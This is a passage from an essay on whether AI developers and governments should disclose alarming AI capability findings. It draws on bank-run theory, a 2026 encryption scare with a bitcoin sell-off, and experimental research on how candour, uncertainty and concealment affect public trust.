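A bank can fail because enough of its customers expect it to, and a frightening AI test result might give them a reason to expect it. People could then lose access to their money without any cyberattack. A run is a rush to withdraw or sell that is rational for each person because they expect others to do the same. Runs are the hardest case for anyone who says that panic is rare, because people can start one while calm.

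### Why calm depositors run

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard explanation of bank runs in 1983. A bank promises depositors their money on demand but lends most of it out for years. If it has to sell those loans in a hurry, it gets less than they are worth. Suppose a bank owes each of 100 depositors 1 whenever they ask. If they all wait until the borrowers repay, each gets 1.1. If they all ask now, the bank has to sell everything and raises only 80 of the 100 it owes. The table shows one depositor's prospects.

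| | If the others wait | If the others run |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting pays | 1.1 | 0 |
| Running pays | 1 | 0.8 on average |

The average is 0.8 because the bank pays people in the order they arrive, so the first 80 are repaid in full and the last 20 get nothing. Each depositor does best by doing what the others do, so either waiting or running can sustain itself, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases. But a run destroys 30, because the depositors share 80 instead of 110.

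A little doubt is enough to start a run. If x is the chance that everyone else runs, waiting pays 1.1(1 − x) on average, while running pays (1 − x) + 0.8x. Running is better once x is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even a depositor who is 88% sure that everyone else will wait should run.

Leaving can become the better choice even if only some depositors run. To pay out 1 early, the bank must sell loans that cost it 1.25. After 27 early withdrawals, it has sold loans that cost 33.75, and the remaining 66.25 will grow to about 72.9. That is slightly less than 1 for each of the 73 people who waited, so they would have done better to leave too.

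A false story can start a run, because even someone who knows it is false may withdraw their money if they think other people might believe it. A public announcement is more dangerous than a private rumor, since everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too.

Diamond and Dybvig's best-known remedy is for the government to guarantee every depositor 1 whatever happens. People who wait then lose nothing when others run, so nobody has a reason to hurry. A credible guarantee may cost very little, because the run never starts. A central bank can also lend the bank cash so that the bank doesn't have to sell its loans for 80.

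Deposit guarantees are capped, and at Silicon Valley Bank in California more than 90% of deposits were above the cap. On 8 March 2023 the bank told investors that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise money. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. An honest announcement set off the run, although the losses were real and the bank could not have hidden them for long.

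An AI finding would be most likely to cause a bank run if it exposed a weakness at one named bank, because customers could move their money to another. If the weakness affected all banks alike, customers could avoid it only by turning their deposits into cash or goods. Deposit insurance covers a bank's failure but not necessarily theft from an account, so officials would also have to explain who would refund stolen money.

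### The Bank of England's secret loans

The best precedent for withholding alarming news comes from British banking. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The support should have made depositors safer, but they queued outside the lender's branches for days, until the government guaranteed their money. British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so anyone with more than £2,000 in an account had good reason to withdraw it.

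A year later two much larger banks, Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, were running out of cash. This time the Bank of England lent to them in secret. The loans peaked at £61.6 billion in October 2008, and both banks had repaid them by mid-January 2009. The Bank disclosed the loans only in November 2009, when the news could no longer start a run. No queues like Northern Rock's had formed at either bank.

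A public rescue also helped prevent a run. In October 2008 the government announced that it would put £37 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland, HBOS and Lloyds TSB, which was about to take over HBOS. The public knew that British banks were in trouble, and the secrecy hid only how close two of them had come to running out of money.

Keeping the emergency loans to HBOS secret also meant that Lloyds shareholders voted to take over the bank in November 2008 without knowing about them. Many later sued. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Lloyds' directors should have disclosed the loans in suitably guarded terms, but the claim failed because the shareholders could not show that disclosure would have changed the outcome.

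Even so, the case for secrecy in 2008 was strong. The Bank was fixing the problem while it kept quiet, a public body made the decision, and it later told the public. Most depositors could have used the information only to join a run. A weakness in encryption is different because it exists whether or not anyone believes in it, and central bank lending cannot fix it. Many organisations have to replace their software, and they are unlikely to hurry unless someone tells them why.

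### Rumours about encryption

The largest market reaction so far to an AI capability finding came in December 2026, with news of weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption and related methods such as digital signatures. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, and the related methods prove who sent a message or authorised a payment.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the US government since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the government's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government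 asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

This secret held for months, but another Anthropic finding began to leak in mid-November, when researchers heard about it after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). By Saturday 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, was discussing speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. Other people claimed that models were close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption.

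On Sunday an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the website of a new "Cryptographic Incident Review Group", which was nearly empty except for a space reserved for a forthcoming statement. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) recounts how a rumour then spread from social media to local television that AI had broken RSA, a method that protects much of online banking. People online told one another to fill water jugs and print their documents, while Anthropic said nothing.

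### From Monday to Saturday

On the evening of Monday 30 November, Anthropic published its papers, which described an attack on lattice-based cryptography. This newer approach was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory solve some problems far faster than ordinary machines. Three independent researchers had already confirmed to NPR that the attack was possible in theory but completely impractical. It would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. The attack did not affect RSA, and a fairly simple change to lattice methods would protect against it. One of the researchers complained that speculation had caused "unnecessary alarm".

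Official news about a different set of findings came two days later, on Wednesday 2 December. The NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, new standards that should resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies also issued a calmer joint statement. They disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

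According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement. Both descriptions could be true, because the NSA was addressing people who guard state secrets for decades, but most readers had no way of knowing that. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, noted that the NSA had not specified which systems were affected. The same day, eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for a faster move.

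That night Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, added to the alarm by telling followers on X that he had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not share all the details (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). When someone asked what was affected, he told them to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used kind of cryptography. Asked whether the standard form of RSA had been broken, he replied, "There are things worse than that." He later deleted this reply, and by about 2 a.m. he was telling people that they were not doomed.

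Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that a coin's owner has authorised a payment. Its price fell 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 on Thursday morning. The whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose, and Parekh lists gains on Thursday of 18% for F5 and 14% for both Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

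Experts spent Thursday and Friday trying to calm people without dismissing the warning. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change over quickly. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) repeats his remarks and adds that the centre thought the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not the lattice methods.

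On Saturday 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also brought forward the upgrade of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

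An unnamed US official was blunter, telling Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." That weekend, Parekh writes, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of danger from AI and advised people to stock up on the basics. The two messages were in tension, although stocking up on basics is not the same as hoarding.

### Did the news, the secrecy or good sense sink bitcoin?

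The fall in bitcoin has three plausible explanations. The warnings may have set off a run. The secrecy around them may have set one off by leaving people to imagine the worst. Or holders may have calmly decided that an exposed asset was worth less.

The timing supports the first. Bitcoin fell within hours of the government's warning and Prince's posts, while Anthropic's mild lattice papers had produced no comparable drop. But unlike bank depositors, bitcoin holders are not owed a fixed sum on demand, and there is no shared pool of assets that early sellers can empty. Holders have some reason to watch one another, since selling early gets a better price only if others sell later, but those who wait still own the same number of coins.

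Borrowed money makes the market behave more like a bank. Suppose a trader buys $100 of bitcoin with $10 of their own money and $90 borrowed. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the trader's stake, so the exchange sells the coins before the price falls that far, to protect the lender. The sale pushes the price down a little more and may trigger the next forced sale. Torpey cites data showing that exchanges closed more than $2 billion of such positions. Computers made those sales automatically, rather than traders acting in panic. Some of the $200 billion fall was therefore a chain reaction, though nobody has measured how much.

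The $200 billion fall was also less like a bank run than it sounds. About 20 million bitcoins exist, so an $8,400 fall in the price takes about $168 billion off their total value, even if very few are sold. Every seller found a buyer, and the fall mostly changed who was rich on paper, although it ruined some people who had borrowed. A run in the Diamond-Dybvig example, by contrast, destroys 30 of real wealth because the bank has to break up sound loans. Counting the whole $200 billion as harm from disclosure would therefore greatly overstate C, the cost of overreaction, in the rule for weighing disclosure.

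There is good evidence that secrecy and vagueness made matters worse. The most frightening rumours came before the official news and were mostly wrong about it. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, concludes that prominent executives and influencers filled an "information vacuum" with alarming interpretations. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames the government for refusing to name the affected systems while the experts who could have explained them kept quiet. In posts that were probably the worst possible mix of candour and secrecy, Prince told people to be afraid, hinted at something worse than they had imagined, and gave them nothing to check.

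But more detail might have pushed bitcoin lower. If the weaknesses did affect its signatures, a precise announcement would have left holders no room for doubt. Cryptographers disagreed even about what the NSA's advice implied. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from it that common elliptic curves of the size bitcoin uses were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped one of those curves from its approved list years earlier, so the advice might contain nothing new.

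This disagreement gave holders a sensible reason to sell. Suppose bitcoin would become worthless if somebody could forge its signatures. Its price would then fall by 14% if holders raised their estimate of the chance of forgery from zero to 14%. That estimate may be too high, since bitcoin's users could adopt new signatures before an attack became practical, although agreeing on the change would be slow because no single company runs the network. But it is not hysterical when a respected cryptographer thinks the curves are probably broken.

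The trades also look like judgements about particular assets. Investors sold an asset that depends on cryptography and bought shares in the companies that would help to replace that cryptography. Bitcoin fell further than most other large cryptocurrencies, but many of those also use elliptic curves, so this comparison proves little. There were no reports of a run on ordinary banks, which can reverse payments and update their own software. Prince said no when someone asked whether to turn all their money into cash. Torpey notes that the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since around 2010 moved their coins that week to addresses that hide more information from a possible attacker. If the warnings prompted this, it was a precaution that took little effort and hurt nobody.

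Saturday's statement was a rough test of whether the sell-off was a run. If holders had sold mainly because they expected others to panic, official reassurance should have brought many of them back. The Rupture Brief, a little-known outlet, reports that bitcoin rose about 3% after the statement, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. This counts against a pure run. It fits a reasoned repricing, but also continued uncertainty, because the companies still did not say whether elliptic curves were affected.

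Other things besides the warnings were probably also pushing the price down. Bitcoin fell another 15% between Thursday's low and Saturday's statement, after Prince had softened his tone and experts had urged calm. It had also been falling for months. Sabin puts the drop since 4 September at more than 40%, and going by these prices, close to half of it, or more, came before Prince posted anything.

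The most likely explanation combines all three causes. Official news gave holders a real reason to think bitcoin was riskier, vague hints made them fear more than the evidence supported, and forced sales pushed the price down further in a market that was already falling. How much each contributed is unknown. Finding out would require knowing what the weaknesses affect, then comparing the price before and after the public learned this.

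### Could one post have ended the rumours?

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton University, is the sharpest critic of the companies' conduct. In a New York Times essay on 5 December, which Parekh quotes, she described a cycle in which people panic about AI, the fear turns out to be exaggerated, and the leading laboratories call for rules to slow development. She thought that Anthropic's silence had "greatly fanned the flames" and that a single post could have ended the rumour about RSA.

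Anthropic could truthfully have said on Sunday that its forthcoming papers were about lattices and did not threaten RSA, but many people would have taken this to mean that the company had found nothing else. The rumour that AI companies were hiding discoveries about cryptography was partly true, because Anthropic had already told the government about the weaknesses in systems that people were using. The NSA's warning three days later would have made the denial look like a trick.

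A central bank spokesman who denies every false story about a troubled bank can only fall silent when a story is true, and journalists soon learn what the silence means. The Bank of England's loans stayed secret partly because few people were asking about them, whereas by late November 2026 thousands of people were asking Anthropic. Once a secret has attracted that much speculation, its holder has to give a misleading answer, disclose part of the secret, or stay silent, which people will read as confirmation. The companies eventually chose partial disclosure. They could have prepared it earlier, because they had known for months that they might have to explain these findings.

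### Do AI companies profit from alarm?

Tufekci also argued that the companies profit from these episodes, though she admitted she could not prove they engineered them. On the Monday morning of the RSA rumour, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation of the most advanced AI, OpenAI echoed him, and Anthropic's shares jumped. By the weekend they had closed at a record. Tufekci supports regulation but thinks the rules the laboratories propose would mainly hurt smaller competitors. She wrote that if the companies were really so worried, they could slow down on their own, since they are the ones in the lead.

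Others had made versions of this charge earlier in the year. In July, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings were hype that let the company present itself as more trustworthy than its rivals. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) called the executives' talk of doom a misdirection, objecting that they describe an existential threat as though watching it from outside when they are building it.

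The companies' gains are easier to establish than their motives. Cloudflare's shares also rose after Prince's posts, and the company sells internet security, so he had an interest in people taking the threat seriously. But Cloudflare brought its own upgrade forward from 2029 to 2027, an expensive step which suggests he was sincere. Rising shares can also have an innocent explanation, because a model that can find new mathematics is more valuable than one that can't.

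The encryption weaknesses fit poorly with the theory that companies manufacture alarm. The laboratories reported them privately and kept quiet for months. Anthropic had an incentive to advertise a frightening breakthrough when it held its initial public offering on 19 November, but the public learned of the weaknesses only in December, from the government. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. British officials had also heard about the discovery from the NSA and considered it valid. The companies could still have exploited the alarm once it started, and Tufekci's complaint about the silence over the lattice papers still stands.

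Even if the critics are right that the companies profit from fear, that would be a reason for people to check the companies' warnings, but not a reason to hear fewer of them. Tufekci accordingly wants audits, disclosure of risks, legal liability and real access for independent researchers. A company that exaggerates dangers it can advertise may also hide those that embarrass it, so a policy of silence would leave the public with even less to check.

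### The next warning

Sabin worries most that, after the encryption scare, fewer people will believe the next warning, even if it is as serious as it sounds. In October 2026 researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on, and people feared that much of the internet would go offline. Attackers found the flaws much harder to use than the early warnings had suggested. In November a series of technical failures led to conspiracy theories about AI, but Tufekci attributed the failures to old and brittle software.

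Studies of storm warnings suggest that the cry-wolf effect is usually modest, and these were not all false alarms in the sense that weather researchers use. The PHP flaws existed, the failures in November were never an AI finding, and Anthropic's lattice papers did not claim to break anything that people use. But most people will not distinguish between these events, and will remember that for several days AI was supposed to have broken the internet and that nothing happened.

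The companies and officials could have limited this damage by stating from the start what the findings did not affect. Saturday's statement did some of this by excluding the new standards and separating the weaknesses from the lattice papers. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) responded to the headlines by telling readers that there was no immediate threat but that they should not dismiss the finding. This gives people a better idea of what to do than Prince's more exciting version.

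### Goldwasser's case for careful disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, would withhold some details but continue the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, because people need time to understand a discovery that could threaten systems in use and to prepare a defence. But she argued that people trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. Slowing that work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, since nobody can keep a piece of mathematics inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she too has a commercial interest, though her argument does not depend on it.

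Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly in their statement, but OpenAI seems to have gone further than she would like. Torpey relays a report that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break widely used cryptography. Soghoian thinks such a halt is unwise and unlikely to work, and wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

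Goldwasser's distinction works unusually well for encryption because the remedy already exists. A bank or a hospital can move to the new standards without learning which old method is weak, or how, so the government could warn everyone and still tell attackers very little. Bitcoin holders were worse off because they needed to know whether their own asset was exposed, and naming the affected mathematics might also have shown attackers where to look. The risk of attack, rather than the risk of panic, could justify keeping the name secret for a while.

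## Does secrecy cost trust, or does candour?

The BSE Inquiry concluded that years of reassurance about beef had damaged confidence in official statements. Critics of secrecy often generalise from such cases and say that secrecy destroys trust. They usually mean three things: that openness raises trust, that people lose trust when they discover a concealment, and that people with less trust respond less to later warnings. The case against withholding a finding depends only on the last two. Even if openness reduced trust a little, withholding could still do more harm if people discovered it.

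### Openness about drawbacks

The largest relevant experiments concern COVID-19 vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports the effects of different messages on more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some messages were vague and reassuring, while others openly described either good or bad features of a vaccine. Openness about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

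In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen argues that the hesitancy caused by open messages is "reason-based", so authorities can still answer it. Vague messages make people suspect that somebody is misleading them, which is harder to put right.

The lower acceptance is harmful because vaccines save lives. If a developer announces that its model can do something dangerous, the equivalent effect is that some customers stop using the model. That hurts the developer, though it may be a sensible precaution. But the gain in trust may not carry over as easily, because a developer would be admitting a fault in its own product, whereas the health authorities were describing one made by other organisations.

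Other studies find smaller benefits or none. In a British trial described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote a persuasive vaccine message to give a balanced account of benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers trusted it no less, and those who started out neutral or negative trusted it slightly more. *Transparency and trust* reports three experiments on a government organisation and calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that it did not raise trust, but trust could fall if people were disappointed by how open the government was. In the wider research on government openness, the average effect on trust is positive but small, so a developer should not expect candour to raise trust much.

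### Admitting uncertainty

Capability findings are often uncertain, and executives may fear that admitting this will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one, participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

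The table shows the pooled effects from all four experiments, relative to giving the figure alone. The numbers are effect sizes (d), which are differences between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
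| Statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague verbal caveat reduced it somewhat. The size of the range made little difference. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not take it to mean that the figure was uncertain.

The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Some had seen a rate of 3.9%, and others the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

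Some people react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites an experiment in which giving a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered trust in scientists. An AI warning is more like a forecast of deaths than an unemployment rate, so the BBC result may be too encouraging. Still, a developer that has measured something should give the numbers. "The model helped between 10% and 30% of novices" is more useful than "the results were uncertain", and probably less damaging to trust.

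Stressing doubt can also mislead people. The CDC's information on vaccines and autism used to reflect the scientific consensus that there is no link, but in 2025 the agency changed it to say that nobody could rule one out. In an experiment, nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of the CDC's information (University of Copenhagen, 2026). According to the University of Erfurt, the new version lowered both trust in health authorities and willingness to vaccinate. AI developers also say that they "cannot rule out" a capability. If their tests point strongly one way, they should say so, because the phrase alone can make a remote possibility sound like an open question.

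### Hyde's paradox

In *Lying increases trust in science*, the philosopher Byron Hyde (2025) starts from the paradox that trust in science is supposed to require transparency, yet transparency sometimes reduces trust. Hyde's explanation is that transparency about good news raises trust while transparency about bad news lowers it, because many people have an idealised picture of scientists as impartial and hardly ever wrong.

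Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*, also by Hyde, gives two examples. When American doctors had to disclose their financial ties to drug companies, trust in doctors fell. In 2009 somebody hacked the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and leaked thousands of emails. Several inquiries found no wrongdoing, but some people read the emails as evidence of a conspiracy to hide data.

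Hyde argues that even if only good news builds trust, "noble lies" by institutions about bad news are a fake solution, because most people think such lies are wrong and the truth usually comes out. It would be better to teach people that scientists are fallible but can still do good work.

Petersen and colleagues found that openness about bad news raised trust compared with vague reassurance. This does not necessarily conflict with Hyde's argument, which compares bad news with good. It also matters whether the bad news is about the product, like a vaccine's side effects, or about the person disclosing it, like a doctor's payments from a drug company. An AI developer might have to disclose both kinds. "Our model can break into hospital computers" is mostly about the model, and "we missed several warning signs" is about the company. Hyde's argument applies best to the second kind, which a company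 is most tempted to leave out.

The climate emails are a weak example of candour damaging trust, because the scientists did not publish them. People read private messages exposed by a hack, without the context needed to understand them, and many assumed the scientists had been hiding something. The university might have fared better if it had published more of its data and methods beforehand.

A fall in trust can also be deserved. If a developer's safeguards have failed, people who rely on it less are correcting a mistake. Hyde makes a related point in a review of a European Commission report that advises communicators to be trustworthy and let trust follow. Hyde objects that trustworthy conduct does not reliably produce trust. The objection is fair, and honesty may not earn a developer the trust it hopes for. But the public benefits from trusting the right companies, which is harder when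 a company protects its reputation by hiding a danger.

### The cost of being found out

The classic evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain comes from a study the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1993. He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes and rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly each would affect their trust in the plant's managers. Some events should have raised trust, such as notifying neighbours of problems, and others should have lowered it, such as covering a problem up. The students gave the top rating much more often to the bad events than to the good ones.

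Slovic suggested several reasons. An accident or a lie is a definite event that people notice, while a year of safe operation is hardly news. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible, and those who already distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds. The one good event with a large effect was setting up a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to close the plant. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025) distinguishes between disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and letting people criticise and impose sanctions. The students seem to have cared most about the power to impose sanctions.

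Slovic's study was small and hypothetical, and the events were not matched for severity. A cover-up is more extreme than a notice to the neighbours, so part of the difference may come from the choice of examples. Later research found the same pattern but qualified it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. They also examined existing attitudes, because bad news may count for more with people who already expect it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both people's initial trust and the type of news mattered. An organisation that people already trust may therefore keep that trust after bad news, but AI companies can't count on this,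 given how worried the public already is.

A British experiment came closer to testing what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half heard that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other half heard that it was 50–70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups then heard that the best research put the figure closer to 40%.

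The two announcements inspired equal trust at first. After the correction, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the cautious version would have more trust about 60% of the time. The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range, but admitting uncertainty still limited the loss of trust. Stedtnitz et al. found something similar in a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people. Stating uncertainty about a vaccine did little harm at first and partly offset the effect of later bad news that fell within the stated range.

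These experiments are good evidence against overconfidence, but nobody in them hid anything. A person who learns that a government knew the lower figure all along would presumably react more strongly. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* looked at real communication, surveying 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. But people who dislike vaccines have a reason to blame the authorities, and they may not know what changed their minds.

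### Secrecy without deception

The philosopher O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of extracts from her BBC Reith Lectures, doubted that ever more disclosure and auditing would restore trust. She argued that deception, rather than secrecy, destroys trust. People trust doctors who keep confidences, for instance, and an organisation can publish a lot of information and still mislead people. By this argument, a developer could keep a finding private without betraying anybody, as long as it said nothing false.

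But a developer can deceive people without stating anything false. If it publishes a safety report for every model and leaves the most alarming result out of one, readers will assume that report is complete. The BSE case is awkward for O'Neill, because the public felt betrayed by a government that had not lied. She could reply that the reassurances misled people by leaving out what officials had learned. That is a good reply, but it implies that if a company regularly talks about safety, nearly all of its secrecy would be deceptive.

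Levine and Schweitzer (2015), however, argue in *Prosocial Lies* that researchers have confused deception with selfishness. In their experiments, people often trusted someone more after that person told a lie that benefited somebody else. An official who hides a danger to spare people distress might hope to be trusted for the same reason.

That hope is probably misplaced. Levine and Schweitzer measured much of this trust by how much money participants would hand to the liar, hoping to get some back, which is trust in a person's kindness. When they used a different game to test whether people would rely on the liar's word, well-meant lies reduced trust. A warning is useful only if people rely on the word of whoever gives it. The public would also have to believe that the lie was for their benefit, which is harder when the liar is a company with a product to sell.

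### Distrust in a later emergency

Losing trust matters most if it changes what people do. O'Neill points out that people tell pollsters they distrust institutions they still use. Those who really mistrust tap water can drink bottled water, but most don't. Most of the experiments above measured only what people said, so they may overstate how much a lost reputation would matter in an emergency.

Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, combined 61 studies covering more than 3.6 million observations and found that trust in political institutions was weakly to moderately related to several outcomes, including compliance with government policy. About 77% of the data came from surveys that measured trust and the outcome at the same time, so those surveys cannot show which caused the other. Devine notes that people's views of a policy can also change how much they trust the government.

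During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, Robert Blair and colleagues surveyed residents of the capital, Monrovia, and found that people who distrusted the government took fewer precautions and were less likely to obey restrictions. This was also a single survey, and the distrust did not come from the government concealing anything in particular.

Two studies of exposed deceptions are more informative, though neither involved a later emergency. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, leaving them untreated and misleading them about their illness. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker compared the health of older Black men before and after newspapers exposed the study in 1972. After the exposure, men closer to Tuskegee saw doctors less and died sooner than those further away. They estimated that the revelation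 reduced the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to about a year and a half. This assumes that nothing else changed differently for men near Tuskegee at the same time.

In July 2011, the Pakistani public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that child vaccination then fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support, by 12–20% for each standard deviation of support. The Taliban used the story in propaganda against vaccines, so the fall reflects both the deception and the propaganda.

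Both deceptions were far worse than withholding a test result, so we can't use them to estimate how much trust an AI developer would lose. But they show that distrust can change behaviour in very harmful ways and spread well beyond the culprit. Pakistani children missed vaccines offered by health workers who had deceived nobody. If one AI company hid a danger, people might ignore a later warning from a more honest company or from the government.

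The Tuskegee study lasted forty years and still came out, and its exposure harmed people who had not chosen the risk. This weakens the case a defender of secrecy could make, that the damage came from exposure and these secrets should have stayed hidden.

### Experiments on AI messages

Experiments about AI have so far mostly measured concern or willingness to act. In three experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025, 10,800 people in Britain and the United States read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout.

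Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which would do this best. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group, which is the opposite of what someone who feared panic would expect. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

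Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied trust more directly, though among people who use AI rather than companies that build it. In 13 experiments published in 2025, they found that people who admitted using AI for their work were trusted less than those who said nothing. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. The first finding supports Hyde, and the second supports the critics of secrecy. Whether candour or secrecy is likely to preserve more trust then depends on the chance of getting caught, as in the rule for weighing disclosure.

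None of these studies compared a developer that reported a dangerous capability with one caught hiding it. Researchers could easily run that comparison with invented companies, but short hypothetical messages can't reproduce months of news coverage or the feeling of having been at risk without knowing it. Real cases are also hard to interpret. For example, Australians learned of the Medicare breach and of OpenAI's delay in reporting it on the same day, so even a survey that week could not easily have separated anger at the breach from anger at the delay.

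## Do people have a right to know even if the news may harm them?

People can feel wronged by a secret that did them no harm. A patient whose doctor hid a diagnosis may object that she had the right to decide how to spend her remaining time. People could make the same objection to a company that withheld an AI finding, whether or not disclosing it would have had the best results.

### People at risk and people who vote

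The most direct argument for a right to know is that anyone who exposes other people to a danger owes them the information they need to protect themselves. If a company builds a model that could help criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears part of the risk without having agreed to it. By keeping quiet, the company decides for the hospital how much risk it will run. The duty is strongest for a developer, because it created the danger. A government that only learned of the danger has a different reason to speak, since its job is to protect the public.

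This right covers what people need in order to act, so it doesn't entitle anyone to instructions for an attack. It can still apply when people can do nothing about the danger itself, as with Sommer's asteroid, because they can use the news to make other decisions. Someone who learned that a disaster was likely might move closer to her family or put off having a child.

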